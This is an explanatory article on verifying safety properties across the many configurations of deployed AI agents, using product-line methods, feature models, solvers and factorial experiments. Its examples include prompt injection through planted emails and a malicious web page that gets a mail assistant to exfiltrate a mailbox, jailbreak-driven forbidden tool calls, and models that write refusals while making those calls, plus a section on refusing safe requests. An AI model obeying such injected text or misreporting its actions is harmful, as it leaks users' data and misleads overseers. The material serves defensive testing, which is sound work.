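# Verifying safety properties across the configurations of a deployed AI system

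## What it means to verify every configuration of an AI system

A company that deploys an AI system usually runs many versions of it at once. Customers get different instructions, different tools and sometimes different underlying models, and each combination can behave differently. Verifying a safety property across configurations means determining, for every combination that can run, whether a specified bad event is possible. The methods come mostly from software engineering, where makers of cars and phones faced the same problem decades earlier.

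A hypothetical vendor sells the same mail assistant to a law firm and a travel agency. Both copies run on the same language model. The law firm's copy can search the mailbox and draft replies, and is instructed to maintain strict confidentiality. The travel agency's copy can also send mail by itself and open web pages, and is instructed to answer quickly. Before the sale, the vendor tests the law firm's copy by planting messages in the inbox that tell the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. No mail leaves in three hundred attempts, and the vendor ships both copies based on that result.

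The result is almost useless for the travel agency, whose copy has a tool for sending mail. The law firm's copy passed because it lacks that tool, so it couldn't have sent any mail regardless of what the model wrote.

Configuration differences that seem more minor can also affect safety. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three kinds of surrounding software. One kind, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends the parts to separate model calls and merges the answers. On the same test items for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These opposite effects are hard to see in the overall results, where the type of surrounding software explained only 0.5% of the variation in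 outcomes and two of the three kinds stayed within two points of direct use. Part of the map-reduce effect is an artefact, because the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the separate calls, so the models were in effect answering a different question. Even so, anyone who had tested one of these two models and assumed the other would change the same way would have got the direction wrong.

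### The parts of a deployed system

The central component is the neural model, here a large language model. It is a trained network that only takes in text and produces text, usually with some randomness in the choice of words. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into action. It assembles the model's context, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness Engineering*, emphasise that the harness is external to the model and list eleven components of it, including a context manager, a registry of tools and a permission boundary.

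A tool is a function that the harness runs when the model calls it, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. A permission is a rule in the harness that determines which calls go through and whether a person must approve them first. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the harness places before the conversation. If the system prompt includes the instruction "never send mail outside the company", the model will probably comply, but nothing blocks the call if it doesn't. A permission with the same rule would block the call.

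Authors use "harness" and "scaffold" differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* puts the system prompt and tool descriptions under scaffolding and uses "harness" for the loop that calls the model. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, uses "scaffolding" for the task material an agent starts with. A reader of a claim about "the harness" therefore has to look up which parts the claim covers.

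A configuration is a complete choice of settings that yields a system that can run. The settings are the model variant, system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards, such as a filter that screens incoming mail. An option is a single setting that can differ between configurations. Model variants are versions of the neural model that differ in size, release, fine-tuning or numerical precision. A family is the set of all valid configurations of one system, and the two copies of the mail assistant belong to the same family.

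A complete choice of settings is harder to specify than it sounds. *HEPTABench* also counts differences between model providers as part of a configuration, because two companies that advertise the same model may route requests, sample words or handle context differently. Leaving out the harness is a worse omission than leaving out the provider. As Anthropic puts it, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a bare model's answers to safety questions are poor evidence of how that model acts once it has tools.

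### Safety properties, proofs and tests

A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a finite run can refute it. For example, a single run in which the system forwards a mailbox refutes the property "the system never forwards a mailbox." "Every customer eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because the reply could still come after any finite run.

Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and examines what happens. An AI developer's "eval" is a test that consists of an input and some logic for grading the output. Verification is an argument, usually one that a computer carries out, about every run that a description of the system allows, so its result is only as reliable as the description is accurate. A test uses the real system but covers only the runs that took place. With a language model, even one input can need more than one test, because the same prompt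 can lead to a different run the next time. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) locates unsafe behaviour in the long tail of possible runs, because developers have trained the model to refuse, which makes unsafe runs improbable but still possible. An assistant that leaks once in a thousand attempts, on average, has about a 74% chance of completing three hundred attempts without a leak.

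An automated check is sound if it misses no violation and complete if it never raises a false alarm about a safe configuration. Either property alone is easy to achieve. For example, a checker that rejects every configuration is sound. Bertrand Meyer recalls in Communications of the ACM that, for all sufficiently interesting questions about programs, Rice's theorem rules out having both. He would give up completeness first because a missed error does more damage, though he adds that users soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. The theorem concerns programs in general, but a checker can be both sound and complete with respect to a description with finitely many states, such as a simplified model of a harness.

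Authors also differ on which property they call "sound" and which "complete". In *A Classification and Survey of Analysis Strategies for Software Product Lines*, Thüm, Apel and colleagues call an analysis sound when every fault it reports is real, and complete when it finds every fault. Meyer explains that the terms swap when one reverses what counts as the good case. It is safest to check whether an author means to exclude false alarms or missed faults.

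### How quickly configurations multiply

A system with n options that can each be turned on or off independently has 2ⁿ configurations, because each option doubles the number. Ten options give 1,024 configurations and twenty give 1,048,576. At one minute each, checking all the configurations of twenty options takes about two years, and adding one more option doubles that to about four. Thüm and colleagues calculate that 33 options give more configurations than there are people on Earth, and that checking them all at one second each would take over 272 years.

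Options with more than two values multiply the number of configurations in the same way. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, pairs each of nine models with five harnesses, which gives 45 systems to run even without varying prompts or permissions.

Rules about which options can be combined reduce the number of configurations, but often not enough to make checking them all practical. *GEAR* (Sanwouo, Zine and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for configuring groups of AI agents. The tool uses a feature model, which is a formal description of the options ("features" in product-line terminology) and the rules for combining them. The model has 53 features. If each could be turned on or off freely, there would be about 9 × 10¹⁵ combinations. The rules leave about 2.4 × 10⁸, which would still take more than seven years to check at one second each.

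Researchers have tested all 26,256 valid configurations of JHipster, an open-source generator of web applications with 48 features. According to *A Decade of Featured Transition Systems* (Cordy, Devroey and colleagues, 2019), this required eight person-months to set up the infrastructure, 5.2 terabytes of disk space and 4,376 hours of computing, or ten minutes per configuration. One run of a test is usually enough for conventional software like JHipster, but AI agents need repeated runs in every configuration because their results vary. In the experiments in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores was noise from one run to the next.

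### Four ways to cover a family

Thüm and colleagues illustrate the alternatives with a small program that stores objects. It has four valid configurations: the store holds either one object or many, and access control is either on or off. With access control on, a user can seal the store, after which nobody should be able to read from it. The configuration with many objects and access control breaks this rule, because the store for many objects has an extra function that reads all of them at once, and the access-control code does not cover that function. This is an interaction, an effect that appears only when options are combined.

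The simplest strategy is to build all four configurations and check each one. This finds the faulty configuration, needs only existing tools, and is exactly as sound and complete as the individual checks. For a family of a few dozen configurations, there may be no reason to use a more sophisticated method.

Sampling means checking only some of the family's configurations. If the underlying check raises no false alarms, every violation it finds is real, but the sample guarantees nothing about the configurations outside it, so the check is no longer sound for the whole family. In the object store, a sample of one configuration that has a single object with access control and another that has many objects without it includes every option but misses the fault. Larger samples can do very well. *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) reports that 126 of JHipster's more than 26,000 configurations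 were enough to find all the faults, although confirming this required testing the rest.

Family-based verification analyses all the configurations together. It works on the shared code, or on one model of the whole family, along with the rules for valid combinations, and tracks which options each behaviour requires. The result is a condition, for example that the seal fails when access control and storage for many objects are both on. Because the analysis can treat shared behaviour once, the effort depends mainly on the size of the code and how much the configurations have in common, and far less on how many there are. Thüm and colleagues cite one such analysis that found 1,776 defects in the Linux kernel in fifteen minutes. If the method is sound, its conclusion holds for every valid configuration, including those that no customer has ordered yet. The drawbacks are that engineers have to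 adapt their verification tools, the problem may outgrow the computer's memory, and the analyst must know all the options in advance, which is difficult for an AI product whose customers can connect tools of their own.

The remaining strategy is to check components separately and combine the results. This requires n checks for n components instead of up to 2ⁿ, and changing one component doesn't invalidate the checks on the others. But these checks alone don't cover interactions. The storage code and the access-control code can each work correctly while the sealed store still leaks. A second step must therefore compare the assumptions behind each component's check with what the other components actually provide. The result holds for every configuration only if those assumptions cover every way one component can affect another. An engineer can write them down for a mail tool and an approval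 rule, but this is much harder for a language model, because its next sentence may depend on any word in its context.

### From product lines to AI agents

These strategies grew out of work on software product lines, which are families of similar programs that a company builds from shared code. Nazar (2026), in *Software Product Line Engineering*, traces the idea to the computer scientist David Parnas, who argued that programmers should design families of programs from the outset. In 1990, feature-oriented domain analysis, a method from the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, made the feature the basic unit for describing how products differ. Makers of cars, phones, televisions and medical devices, including Bosch, General Motors, Philips and Siemens, adopted product lines. The Linux kernel, which has more than 11,000 features, also counts as a product line, although nobody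 planned it as a commercial one.

Engineers could describe such families well before they could prove much about all the members together. The earliest analyses in the survey by Thüm and colleagues date from 2001. The influential *Model Checking Lots of Systems* (Classen, Heymans and colleagues, 2010) introduced the featured transition system, a single state machine that describes the behaviour of every member of a family. In the paper's example, one diagram covers twelve variants of a vending machine, which differ in features such as tea, free drinks and a cancel button. Model checking, an automatic search through the states that a system can reach, could then check all variants in one run and identify those that violate a property. On a mine-pump controller with 64 variants, this was 3.5 times faster on average than checking the variants separately, and seven times faster at best. That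 is a modest gain for a small family. In a retrospective nine years later, Cordy and colleagues described savings of several orders of magnitude.

AI systems entered this literature late. In February 2026, *Pimp My LLM* (2026) still described the use of such models for language model settings as largely unexplored. The GEAR tool, which followed in October, rejects invalid combinations of settings before it generates any code. For example, it rejects a group of agents set to run both in parallel and in a loop, because those options are mutually exclusive. It does not check whether a valid combination behaves safely.

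### The harness and the neural model

Nearly all work in the product-line tradition assumes a program whose behaviour someone can write down. An engineer can do this for the harness by working out from its code which calls go through in each configuration. Even a developer with full access cannot do it for the neural model. The model's weights are in one sense a complete description, since they fix exactly what it computes, but nobody can read off from billions of weights what it will write about a new message. Nor does any document specify which replies are acceptable for each possible inbox.

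The choice of method depends on which part of the system a property relies on. Consider the property "no mail goes to an outside address unless a person has approved it". If the harness demands approval before every such message, and the model cannot supply the approval itself, the property holds however badly the model behaves. The analyst can assume the model can make any call the harness allows, in any order, and family-based methods apply in full. However, such a proof covers only the property as written. In the travel agency's copy, the assistant can also open web pages, so it can send the contents of a mailbox outside through a web address or an online form. An operator who wants to protect those contents needs a wider property, which may fail in exactly the configurations that have the browsing tool.

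The property "the assistant never tells a customer that a ticket is refundable when it is not" depends entirely on the model, because tool permissions can't prevent a false sentence. The evidence has to come from tests, which can at most give an operator a failure rate with a margin of error for the configurations they represent. Many properties depend on both the model and the harness. For example, a harness may block every attachment that the model has labelled confidential, but it will miss any confidential attachment that the model fails to label. The analyst then has to state what the verification assumes about the model, called the model contract, and someone has to test whether the model meets it in each configuration.

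## Describing the configuration space

Checking every configuration of a system requires knowing which configurations exist. Product-line engineers describe them with a feature model, from which a computer can work out the valid combinations even when there are too many to list. Much of this method applies unchanged to AI systems. It is harder to apply to settings such as the system prompt, where an operator may be able to enter any text instead of choosing from a few known values.

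### Options and rules

Engineers usually draw a feature model as a tree. The root stands for the whole system, and every option has a parent and can be present only if its parent is. A mandatory option is present whenever its parent is, while an optional one may be left out. Options can also be grouped, with each configuration including exactly one member of an alternative group and at least one member of an "or" group. Engineers list constraints between different branches separately, most often in the form "this option requires that one" or "these two exclude each other".

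From here on, the vendor's mail assistant has a fixed set of options. It always reads mail, so reading is mandatory. It runs on exactly one of three models (M1, M2 or M3) and under exactly one of four system prompts (P1 to P4), which makes two alternative groups. Four tools are optional:

- S sends mail.
- W searches the web and opens the pages it finds.
- C runs code in a sandbox without network access.
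- D deletes mail.

The last option, A, is a human approval step. When A is on, every call to S, W or D waits until a person approves it, but calls to C never wait.

There are two constraints. D requires A, because the vendor doesn't want to sell an assistant that deletes mail unasked. M3 excludes C, because M3 cannot write calls in the format the sandbox accepts. The law firm's copy is M1 with P1 and no optional tools, and the travel agency's copy is M1 with P2, S and W.

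Without the constraints, there would be 3 × 4 × 2⁵ = 384 configurations, given three models, four prompts and five options that are each on or off. The first constraint excludes one of the four combinations of D and A, leaving three. The second excludes one of the six combinations of model and C, leaving five. The prompt, S and W are unconstrained, so there are 3 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 240 valid configurations. Subtraction gives the same total. Of the 384 configurations, 96 have D without A and 64 have M3 with C. Sixteen violate both constraints and would otherwise be subtracted twice, so 384 − 96 − 64 + 16 = 240.

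The multiplication works only because the two constraints share no options. When dozens of constraints overlap, nobody can count the valid configurations by hand, so engineers translate the feature model into logic.

### From a tree to a formula

Each option becomes a variable that is true if the option is present and false if it isn't. Each link in the tree and each constraint becomes a condition on those variables.

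| Element | Formula | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| f is a mandatory option below p | f ↔ p | reading mail |
| f is an optional option below p | f → p | S, W, C, D, A |
| f₁ to fₙ are an alternative group below p | p ↔ (f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₙ), and ¬(fᵢ ∧ fⱼ) for every pair | M1 to M3; P1 to P4 |
| f₁ to fₙ are an "or" group below p | p ↔ (f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₙ) | none |
| f requires g | f → g | D → A |
| f excludes g | ¬(f ∧ g) | ¬(M3 ∧ C) |

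The feature model as a whole is all of these conditions joined by "and". In the mail assistant, the root and the reading of mail are always true and drop out. What remains has twelve variables and thirteen conditions:

(M1 ∨ M2 ∨ M3) ∧ ¬(M1 ∧ M2) ∧ ¬(M1 ∧ M3) ∧ ¬(M2 ∧ M3)
∧ (P1 ∨ P2 ∨ P3 ∨ P4) ∧ ¬(Pᵢ ∧ Pⱼ) for each of the six pairs of prompts
∧ (D → A) ∧ ¬(M3 ∧ C)

Twelve variables have 4,096 possible assignments of true and false, and 240 of them satisfy the formula. S and W appear in none of the conditions, but the analyst still has to declare them as variables, or a counting program will return 60 instead of 240.

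A SAT solver searches for an assignment that makes such a formula true, or proves that none exists. Substituting the values is enough to check a complete configuration, but a solver is useful when an operator has made only some of the choices and wants to know what is still open. For example, if the operator has picked M3 and D, adding them to the formula forces A to be true and C to be false, so an order form can tick A and grey out C.

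The solver can also find dead options, which no configuration can contain. A dead option nearly always indicates an error in the constraints. Suppose the vendor rebuilds the sandbox for M3 only and adds the constraint "C requires M3", but forgets to delete the old constraint that M3 excludes C. Both constraints look reasonable alone, but together they rule out C in every configuration. To detect this, the analyst adds C to the formula, and the solver proves that nothing satisfies the result. Testing every option this way takes twelve solver calls here.

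A different program, called a model counter, counts the satisfying assignments. (In logic, a "model" is a satisfying assignment, not a language model.) Counting is harder in general than finding a single assignment, but it lets an analyst measure the size of a problem before studying any behaviour. With S added and A negated, the count for the mail assistant is 40, so a sixth of the configurations in the family let the assistant send mail without asking anybody.

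### Feature models of existing AI systems

*Pimp My LLM*, the largest of the recent examples, presents a feature model of the settings that control text generation in Hugging Face Transformers, an open-source library for running models. Most operators never change these settings. The feature model has 96 features, of which 67 are settings and the rest only group them, and about 9.37 × 10¹² valid configurations. Its constraints came from the library's documentation, source code and trial runs, because no single place listed them all.

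Many of these settings are numbers, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A yes-or-no variable cannot hold a continuous range, so the researchers picked a few values from each range and made each value an option, such as "temperature 0.7". They held other settings constant, including the maximum length of an answer. They were interested in energy use, speed and accuracy, where an estimate between two measured values may well be good enough. Safety results need more care, because a result established at 0.7 doesn't cover an operator who sets 0.8 unless the harness rejects that value or the property doesn't depend on temperature.

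GEAR, a tool for configuring groups of AI agents, generates a working system from a single specification for any of ten agent frameworks. Sanwouo and colleagues compared 32 of the specification's features with each framework and found a way to implement 271 of the 320 feature-framework pairs. Coverage ranged from 23 features in PydanticAI to 31 in CrewAI. Where a framework has no counterpart for a feature, GEAR leaves the feature out of the generated code and records the omission in a conversion report. Two systems generated from the same valid specification can therefore differ from each other and from the specification. If the missing feature were an approval step, the specification would include it but the running system would not. An analyst who works from the specification has to read the conversion report first.

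At Hitachi, the variation comes mostly from the customers' factories. The company sells an agent that suggests why equipment has failed. Yoshimura and Nonaka (2026), in *Industrial AI Agents Beyond RAG*, describe its parts: a language model, the site's maintenance records, design drawings converted into a network of components, and a reasoning procedure taken from a method of accident analysis. In a pilot at Daikin, a maker of air conditioners, GPT-4o with the records alone gave 67% of the causes and remedies that experts gave. With the drawings and the reasoning procedure added, it gave 90%. Both configurations of the agent use the same model, so a customer could not distinguish them by the model's name alone.

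Sanwouo and colleagues summarise Hitachi's study of variability as covering equipment, models, data and operating context. Data is especially hard to describe with a simple option. According to Moriyama, a science writer who interviewed Yoshimura for Hitachi's research site, people still interpret the drawings and enter each plant's structure by hand. A yes-or-no option for drawings would therefore hide as many variants as there are plants, each with its own possible mistakes.

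Cobaleda, Carvajal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Software Product Lines with Machine Learning Components* that yes-or-no features don't suit learned components, and they propose changing the feature model to give each a quality range. Their example is a fraud detector with an accuracy between 0.88 and 0.95, but the same profile lists 0.75 for international transactions at weekends. A single range can easily hide the case that matters. For verification, it seems better to limit the feature model to what is present or absent and put claims about how well a component works in the model contract, where someone can test them.

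### Who sets an option, and when

The developer of the mail assistant decides at each release which models, prompts and tools are available, and builds the two constraints into the harness. The operator, such as the law firm, chooses from these models, prompts and tools when it sets up its copy. The user works with the assistant and answers approval requests but does not choose any settings. All settings stay fixed during a run.

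In real products, the configuration can often change during a run. For example, if the approval window has a "don't ask again" button, a user can turn off the approval requirement halfway through. Checking the configurations before and after the change separately doesn't cover that run. The analyst has to treat the button as part of the system's behaviour, or persuade the developer to remove it.

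Coding agents show how scattered the settings can be. Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, found eight mechanisms for configuring five such agents, none of which offers all eight. The mechanisms include settings files, scripts that run at certain points, definitions of helper agents, and connections to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers can store most of these as files next to their code, where an analyst can find them. But GitHub Copilot takes its general settings and MCP connections from a web page, so an analyst who reads only the files misses them. Copilot also reads instruction files written for other agents, so an edit meant for another agent can also reconfigure Copilot.

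Context files were the most common and least structured configuration mechanism in the 2,853 software projects that Galster and colleagues examined. A context file is a plain-language document that the harness loads into the model's context at every session. Depending on the agent, 61.5% to 100% of projects had one. Among agents with enough projects to judge, the only other mechanisms that passed 20% were rules in Cursor and settings in Gemini. Earlier work that they cite found that developers make small, frequent edits to their context files. For many of these projects, then, the configuration is mainly prose and may change within a week.

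### Settings that resist listing

A feature model cannot capture free text because there are too many possible values. A 1,000-character field, with only 30 possible characters in each position, allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ different prompts. Most are gibberish, but no rule picks out the sensible ones, and two sensible prompts that differ by a sentence may lead the AI model to act differently.

A deployed system can gain new tools after it has been analyzed. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, compared 70 publicly available agent projects and found that most keep their tools in a registry, which an analyst can usually read. Extensions through MCP and plugins were becoming more common. With these, an outside server can provide its list of tools when the harness connects to it, and that list may later change.

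Hu also found that projects favour context kept in files, which can outlast a session. If the assistant writes notes and reads them back the next day, its behaviour depends partly on content that no developer, operator or user chose. It is usually cleaner to leave such memory out of the feature model and treat it as an input that could contain anything. A test that always starts with an empty memory is weak evidence of how an assistant with six months of notes will behave.

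If the provider updates the model served under the name M1 without telling anyone, the formula and the count of 240 configurations stay the same, but 96 of those configurations now contain a model that no one has tested.

For some properties, none of this matters much. If a proof assumes a permissive contract, under which the model may make any call that the harness allows, only the 24 valid combinations of tools and approval need checking. The result holds for every prompt an operator could type and any change the provider makes to M1. It does depend on the harness taking no permissions from the text, which an analyst should verify, because some of the mechanisms in Galster and colleagues' survey can package instructions with executable scripts. The result may also no longer hold when new tools are added, since they expand what the harness allows.

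### Making the list finite

When a property does depend on what the model writes, the operator's freedom has to shrink or the analyst has to assume more.

A prompt template is a fixed text with a few gaps, for example for the company's name and opening hours. Using templates reduces an unlimited number of prompts to a handful of cases to verify, assuming that the contents of the gaps don't affect the safety property. That assumption is plausible for opening hours, but much less plausible for a gap labelled "special instructions", which can contain any text. Even a company name needs a limit on length and characters, or somebody can write an instruction into it.

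Describing prompts by class gives operators more freedom in what they write. The analyst sorts prompts by what they ask for, such as confidentiality or speed, and tests a few from each class. This assumes that the neural model behaves similarly for prompts in the same class, which only measurement can support. Someone also has to place each new prompt in a class. A language model can help with this. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025), for example, uses one to search the written specifications of agents for sources of variation. But the model can overlook a crucial sentence, so its classification of a prompt is evidence but not a guarantee.

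Operators can guard against silent updates by pinning the version, which means requesting a particular dated release of the model instead of "the latest". Cobaleda and colleagues similarly recommend that every learned component carry a record with its identifier and version. With a remote provider, pinning works only if the provider supplies the requested release and does not change the surrounding service. The pin also expires when the provider retires the release. An operator who runs the model on its own machines can check the weights file directly.

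The strictest remedy is to have the harness refuse any configuration that isn't on the list. At start-up it compares the prompt with the four approved texts, reads the names of the model and the connected tools, evaluates the formula, and stops if the result is false. Of the four remedies, this one requires the fewest assumptions about the neural model, and it makes the analysis apply to the system that actually runs. It works only if the harness can read every setting that matters and nobody can start the assistant another way. Its drawback is that a customer who wants a fifth prompt has to wait for someone to analyse it.

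Checking the configuration at start-up isn't enough if an agent's tools can change later. Alsegier (2026), in *From Feature Variability to Agency Variability*, proposes letting an agent choose among approved tools and revise its plans while it runs, but never grant itself new permissions. Fixed rules compare each step with the agent's configuration, and a second language model then judges whether the step suits the agent's role. A proof can rely on the fixed rules, but someone has to measure the second model's error rate.

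### How mistakes in the feature model surface

A missing constraint makes the family look larger than it is. If the analyst forgets that D requires A, the formula admits 320 configurations instead of 240. A check of the property "the assistant never deletes mail without approval" then raises false alarms for the 80 extra configurations, and engineers lose time investigating systems that the harness would never start. For a safety property, the result is still sound because the check covered every configuration that can run.

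For the same reason, extra valid configurations do little harm. Twenty of the 240 have the approval step but no tool that it covers, so they behave just like the same configurations without that step. Another constraint could remove them, but keeping them takes only a little more computing time.

A feature model that excludes configurations the product allows is dangerous because the analysis skips them without warning. For example, the model might include the constraint "D requires A" when only the product's order form enforces it. A support engineer who edits a settings file by hand can then start an assistant that deletes mail unasked, a configuration the analysis treated as impossible. For each constraint, the analyst should be able to name the code that enforces it.

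An unlisted option has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose the vendor adds a calendar tool that can send invitations, with a text field, to any address. If every configuration can include the tool, the family doubles to 480 and the old result covers only half of it. A law firm that bought the assistant without S, so that it could not send anything outside the firm, now has an assistant that can send text out through invitations but is still certified as verified.

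Because there are only 384 combinations, the vendor can test the feature model by trying to start every one. The harness should accept 240 and refuse the other 144. For a large family, the vendor can test only a sample of supposedly valid and supposedly invalid combinations. Such a test catches wrong constraints but can't reveal the calendar tool, because no combination on the list includes it. To find that, someone has to go through everything the harness reads at start-up and during a run, including settings files, web pages and the tool lists of outside servers, and check whether the feature model has an option for each item.

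## Finding out which settings change safety behaviour

When a safety property depends on what the model writes, every configuration needs its own tests unless the analyst can show that some of them behave alike. The law firm's copy received 300 attempts, and repeating that for all 240 of the mail assistant's configurations would take 72,000. If prompts P3 and P4 produce the same behaviour, tests of one can stand for both, leaving 180 configurations to test. But the vendor made the same kind of assumption when it shipped two copies after testing only one. Before merging configurations, the analyst has to vary the options and measure which ones change the result.

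### Varying several options together

The experiment that needs the fewest runs starts from one configuration and changes one option at a time, but it gives the wrong answer when options interact. A factorial experiment avoids this problem by testing every combination of the chosen values.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran such an experiment on six language models with simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. The requests were for data that the rules put off limits, and most of them used a jailbreak, a wording designed to get around a model's safety training. A program recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call. The table gives the percentage of runs without a forbidden call for two of the models and two of the system prompts, which are enough to show an interaction.

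| | Neutral prompt | Prompt that encourages tool use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 50% |

Compared with GPT-5.2 under the neutral prompt, changing only the prompt to the encouraging one lowers the score by 15 percentage points, and changing only the model to DeepSeek lowers it by 10. Adding the two losses predicts a score of 6% for DeepSeek with the encouraging prompt, but the measured score is 50%.

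The main effect of an option is the average change it causes across the values of the other options. Here the encouraging prompt lowers the result by 15 points for one model and raises it by 29 for the other, so its main effect is +7 points. The interaction is the difference between those two changes, 44 points (some textbooks halve it). The main effect is far from the change in either model, so an analyst who looked only at it might have treated the two prompts as nearly equivalent.

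DeepSeek's improvement is also less reassuring than it looks, because much of it came from runs with no tool calls, which can't contain a forbidden call. The encouraging prompt raised the share of these runs from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one call, the safe share rose only from 14% to 22%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why encouragement made this model use its tools less.

In a factorial experiment, each attempt provides evidence about every option. With 50 attempts in each of the mail assistant's 240 configurations, 3,000 attempts test each of the four prompts, and the same 12,000 attempts also test the other options. Because of the constraints, though, all 80 configurations with D also have A, whereas only half of the 160 without D do. A plain comparison of configurations with and without D would therefore attribute part of the effect of approval to the delete tool.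 The fair comparison is between the 80 with D and the 80 that have A but not D.

When there are too many combinations to test, a fractional design tests a carefully chosen subset. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, plan to test five extensions of a coding agent in 16 of their 32 combinations. This subset lets them estimate the average effect of each extension separately from the interaction of each pair, assuming that interactions of three or more are negligible.

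That assumption is risky for security. Suppose a malicious web page can get the mail assistant to email out the contents of the mailbox, but only if W is on so that the assistant can read the page, S is on so that it can send the mail, and A is off. Only one of the eight combinations of these three options allows the leak, and no sum of single and pairwise effects reproduces that pattern. The constraints are also a problem here, because a standard half of the 32 combinations of S, W, C, D and A includes four with D but without A, which the harness will not start.

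If two options always change together, no number of runs can separate their effects. Baltes and Treude reviewed 325 published experiments with coding agents, of which 226 compared harnesses or their settings. In 141 of those, at least one comparison changed the model or the tasks along with the harness, and 35 never varied the harness alone. Only 15 of the 325 gave the exact version of every harness. Naming the harness is not enough because harnesses change often. One study they cite counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five such tools.

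### Separating the effect of a setting from noise

Because of run-to-run noise, two configurations with identical underlying behaviour will rarely get identical scores. To separate the two sources of variation, the analyst writes the score of run j in configuration i as

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is the lasting difference that configuration i makes, and eᵢⱼ is the noise in that run. If a has variance σ²_between and e has variance σ²_within, the share of the total variance that comes from the configuration is

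ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. The spread of repeated runs gives σ²_within directly. The spread of the configurations' average scores overstates σ²_between, because with r repeats noise alone adds σ²_within / r to it. For example, suppose the averages have a variance of 20, the repeats have a variance of 50, and each configuration ran five times. Noise accounts for 50 / 5 = 10 of the 20, which leaves 10 for the configurations and an ICC of 10 / 60, or 17%.

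*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* bases its noise figure of about 54% on experiments in which a coding agent did four scientific tasks, such as estimating from images how far the light of galaxies has shifted towards red. The experiments varied how much information the agent got about the task (four levels), whether it reasoned in writing (three), how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer (four), its time limit (three) and the size of its model (three), giving 432 configurations per task. Running each configuration five times on all four tasks took 8,640 runs, and follow-up experiments with other models and an added checking tool brought the total to 18,240. The 54% covers only runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt at the task. Among all completed runs, noise made up about 61%.

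Task information had the largest main effect, ahead of model size. These two settings also had the largest interaction, and the time limit interacted with both. On the galaxy task, agents without extra information did worse with 20 minutes than with five, apparently because they spent the time on a wrong approach. Agents that knew how to run the right specialist software did better with more time. Agents with a full recipe never failed and got the same score at every time limit, so a tester who gave every agent the recipe would have concluded that the time limit doesn't matter.

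These scores measure how well the agent did its task, not whether it behaved safely, so the ranking of the options doesn't show which ones affect leaks or forbidden calls. The ranking also changed with Claude Sonnet 5, for which the time limit mattered more than the information. A safety tester can still use the study's design but may need more than five runs. Five runs gave a fairly precise average on two of the tasks, but on the galaxy task the margin of error was nearly as large as the gap between a trivial score and the reference score.

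Safety results are noisy too. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, simulated models whose safety differs along a single dimension. That dimension explained 24% of the variation in the results with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. They therefore collected ten answers per prompt from 61 combinations of model and sampling settings, in ten languages. Higher temperatures usually made models less safe.

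The effect of language on safety depended on the model. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 combinations were least safe in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones. The mail assistant's vendor chooses the language of its tests but not of incoming mail, and other languages may produce more unsafe answers than English does.

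### What a system prompt changes

The full experiment by Cartagena and Teixeira used three system prompts that differed only in their last few sentences. The neutral prompt added nothing, another told the model to verify that each action was authorised, and the third told it to call tools proactively. Across the three, the share of runs without a forbidden call ranged from 74% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a spread of 21 points, and from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2, a spread of 57. The other four models fell in between. Much of Claude's advantage came from using tools less. With the neutral prompt it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, and among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

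The experiment also shows why a test of an agent has to check its tool calls. Even with the cautious prompt, 219 of roughly 4,500 runs contained both a refusal in the final text and a forbidden call in the log. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 gave a written refusal in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. A grader who reads only the mail assistant's replies could record "I can't share that" as a success even though the assistant has already sent the mail.

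A prompt that makes a model refuse more often may have made it more careful or merely more reluctant. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people spot faint signals, separates the two. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses, the false alarms. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(90%) = 1.28. Then

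d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability is higher when the model is better at separating unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion is lower when the model is more willing to refuse requests of either kind.

Suppose the mail assistant refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones under P1, which gives d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. Under P2 it refuses 97% of unsafe requests and 25% of safe ones, which gives d′ = 2.56 and c = −0.60. The model tells unsafe requests from safe ones equally well under both prompts, but it refuses more of both under P2. A test made up only of unsafe requests would rank P2 as safer and would not show the increase in refusals of safe requests.

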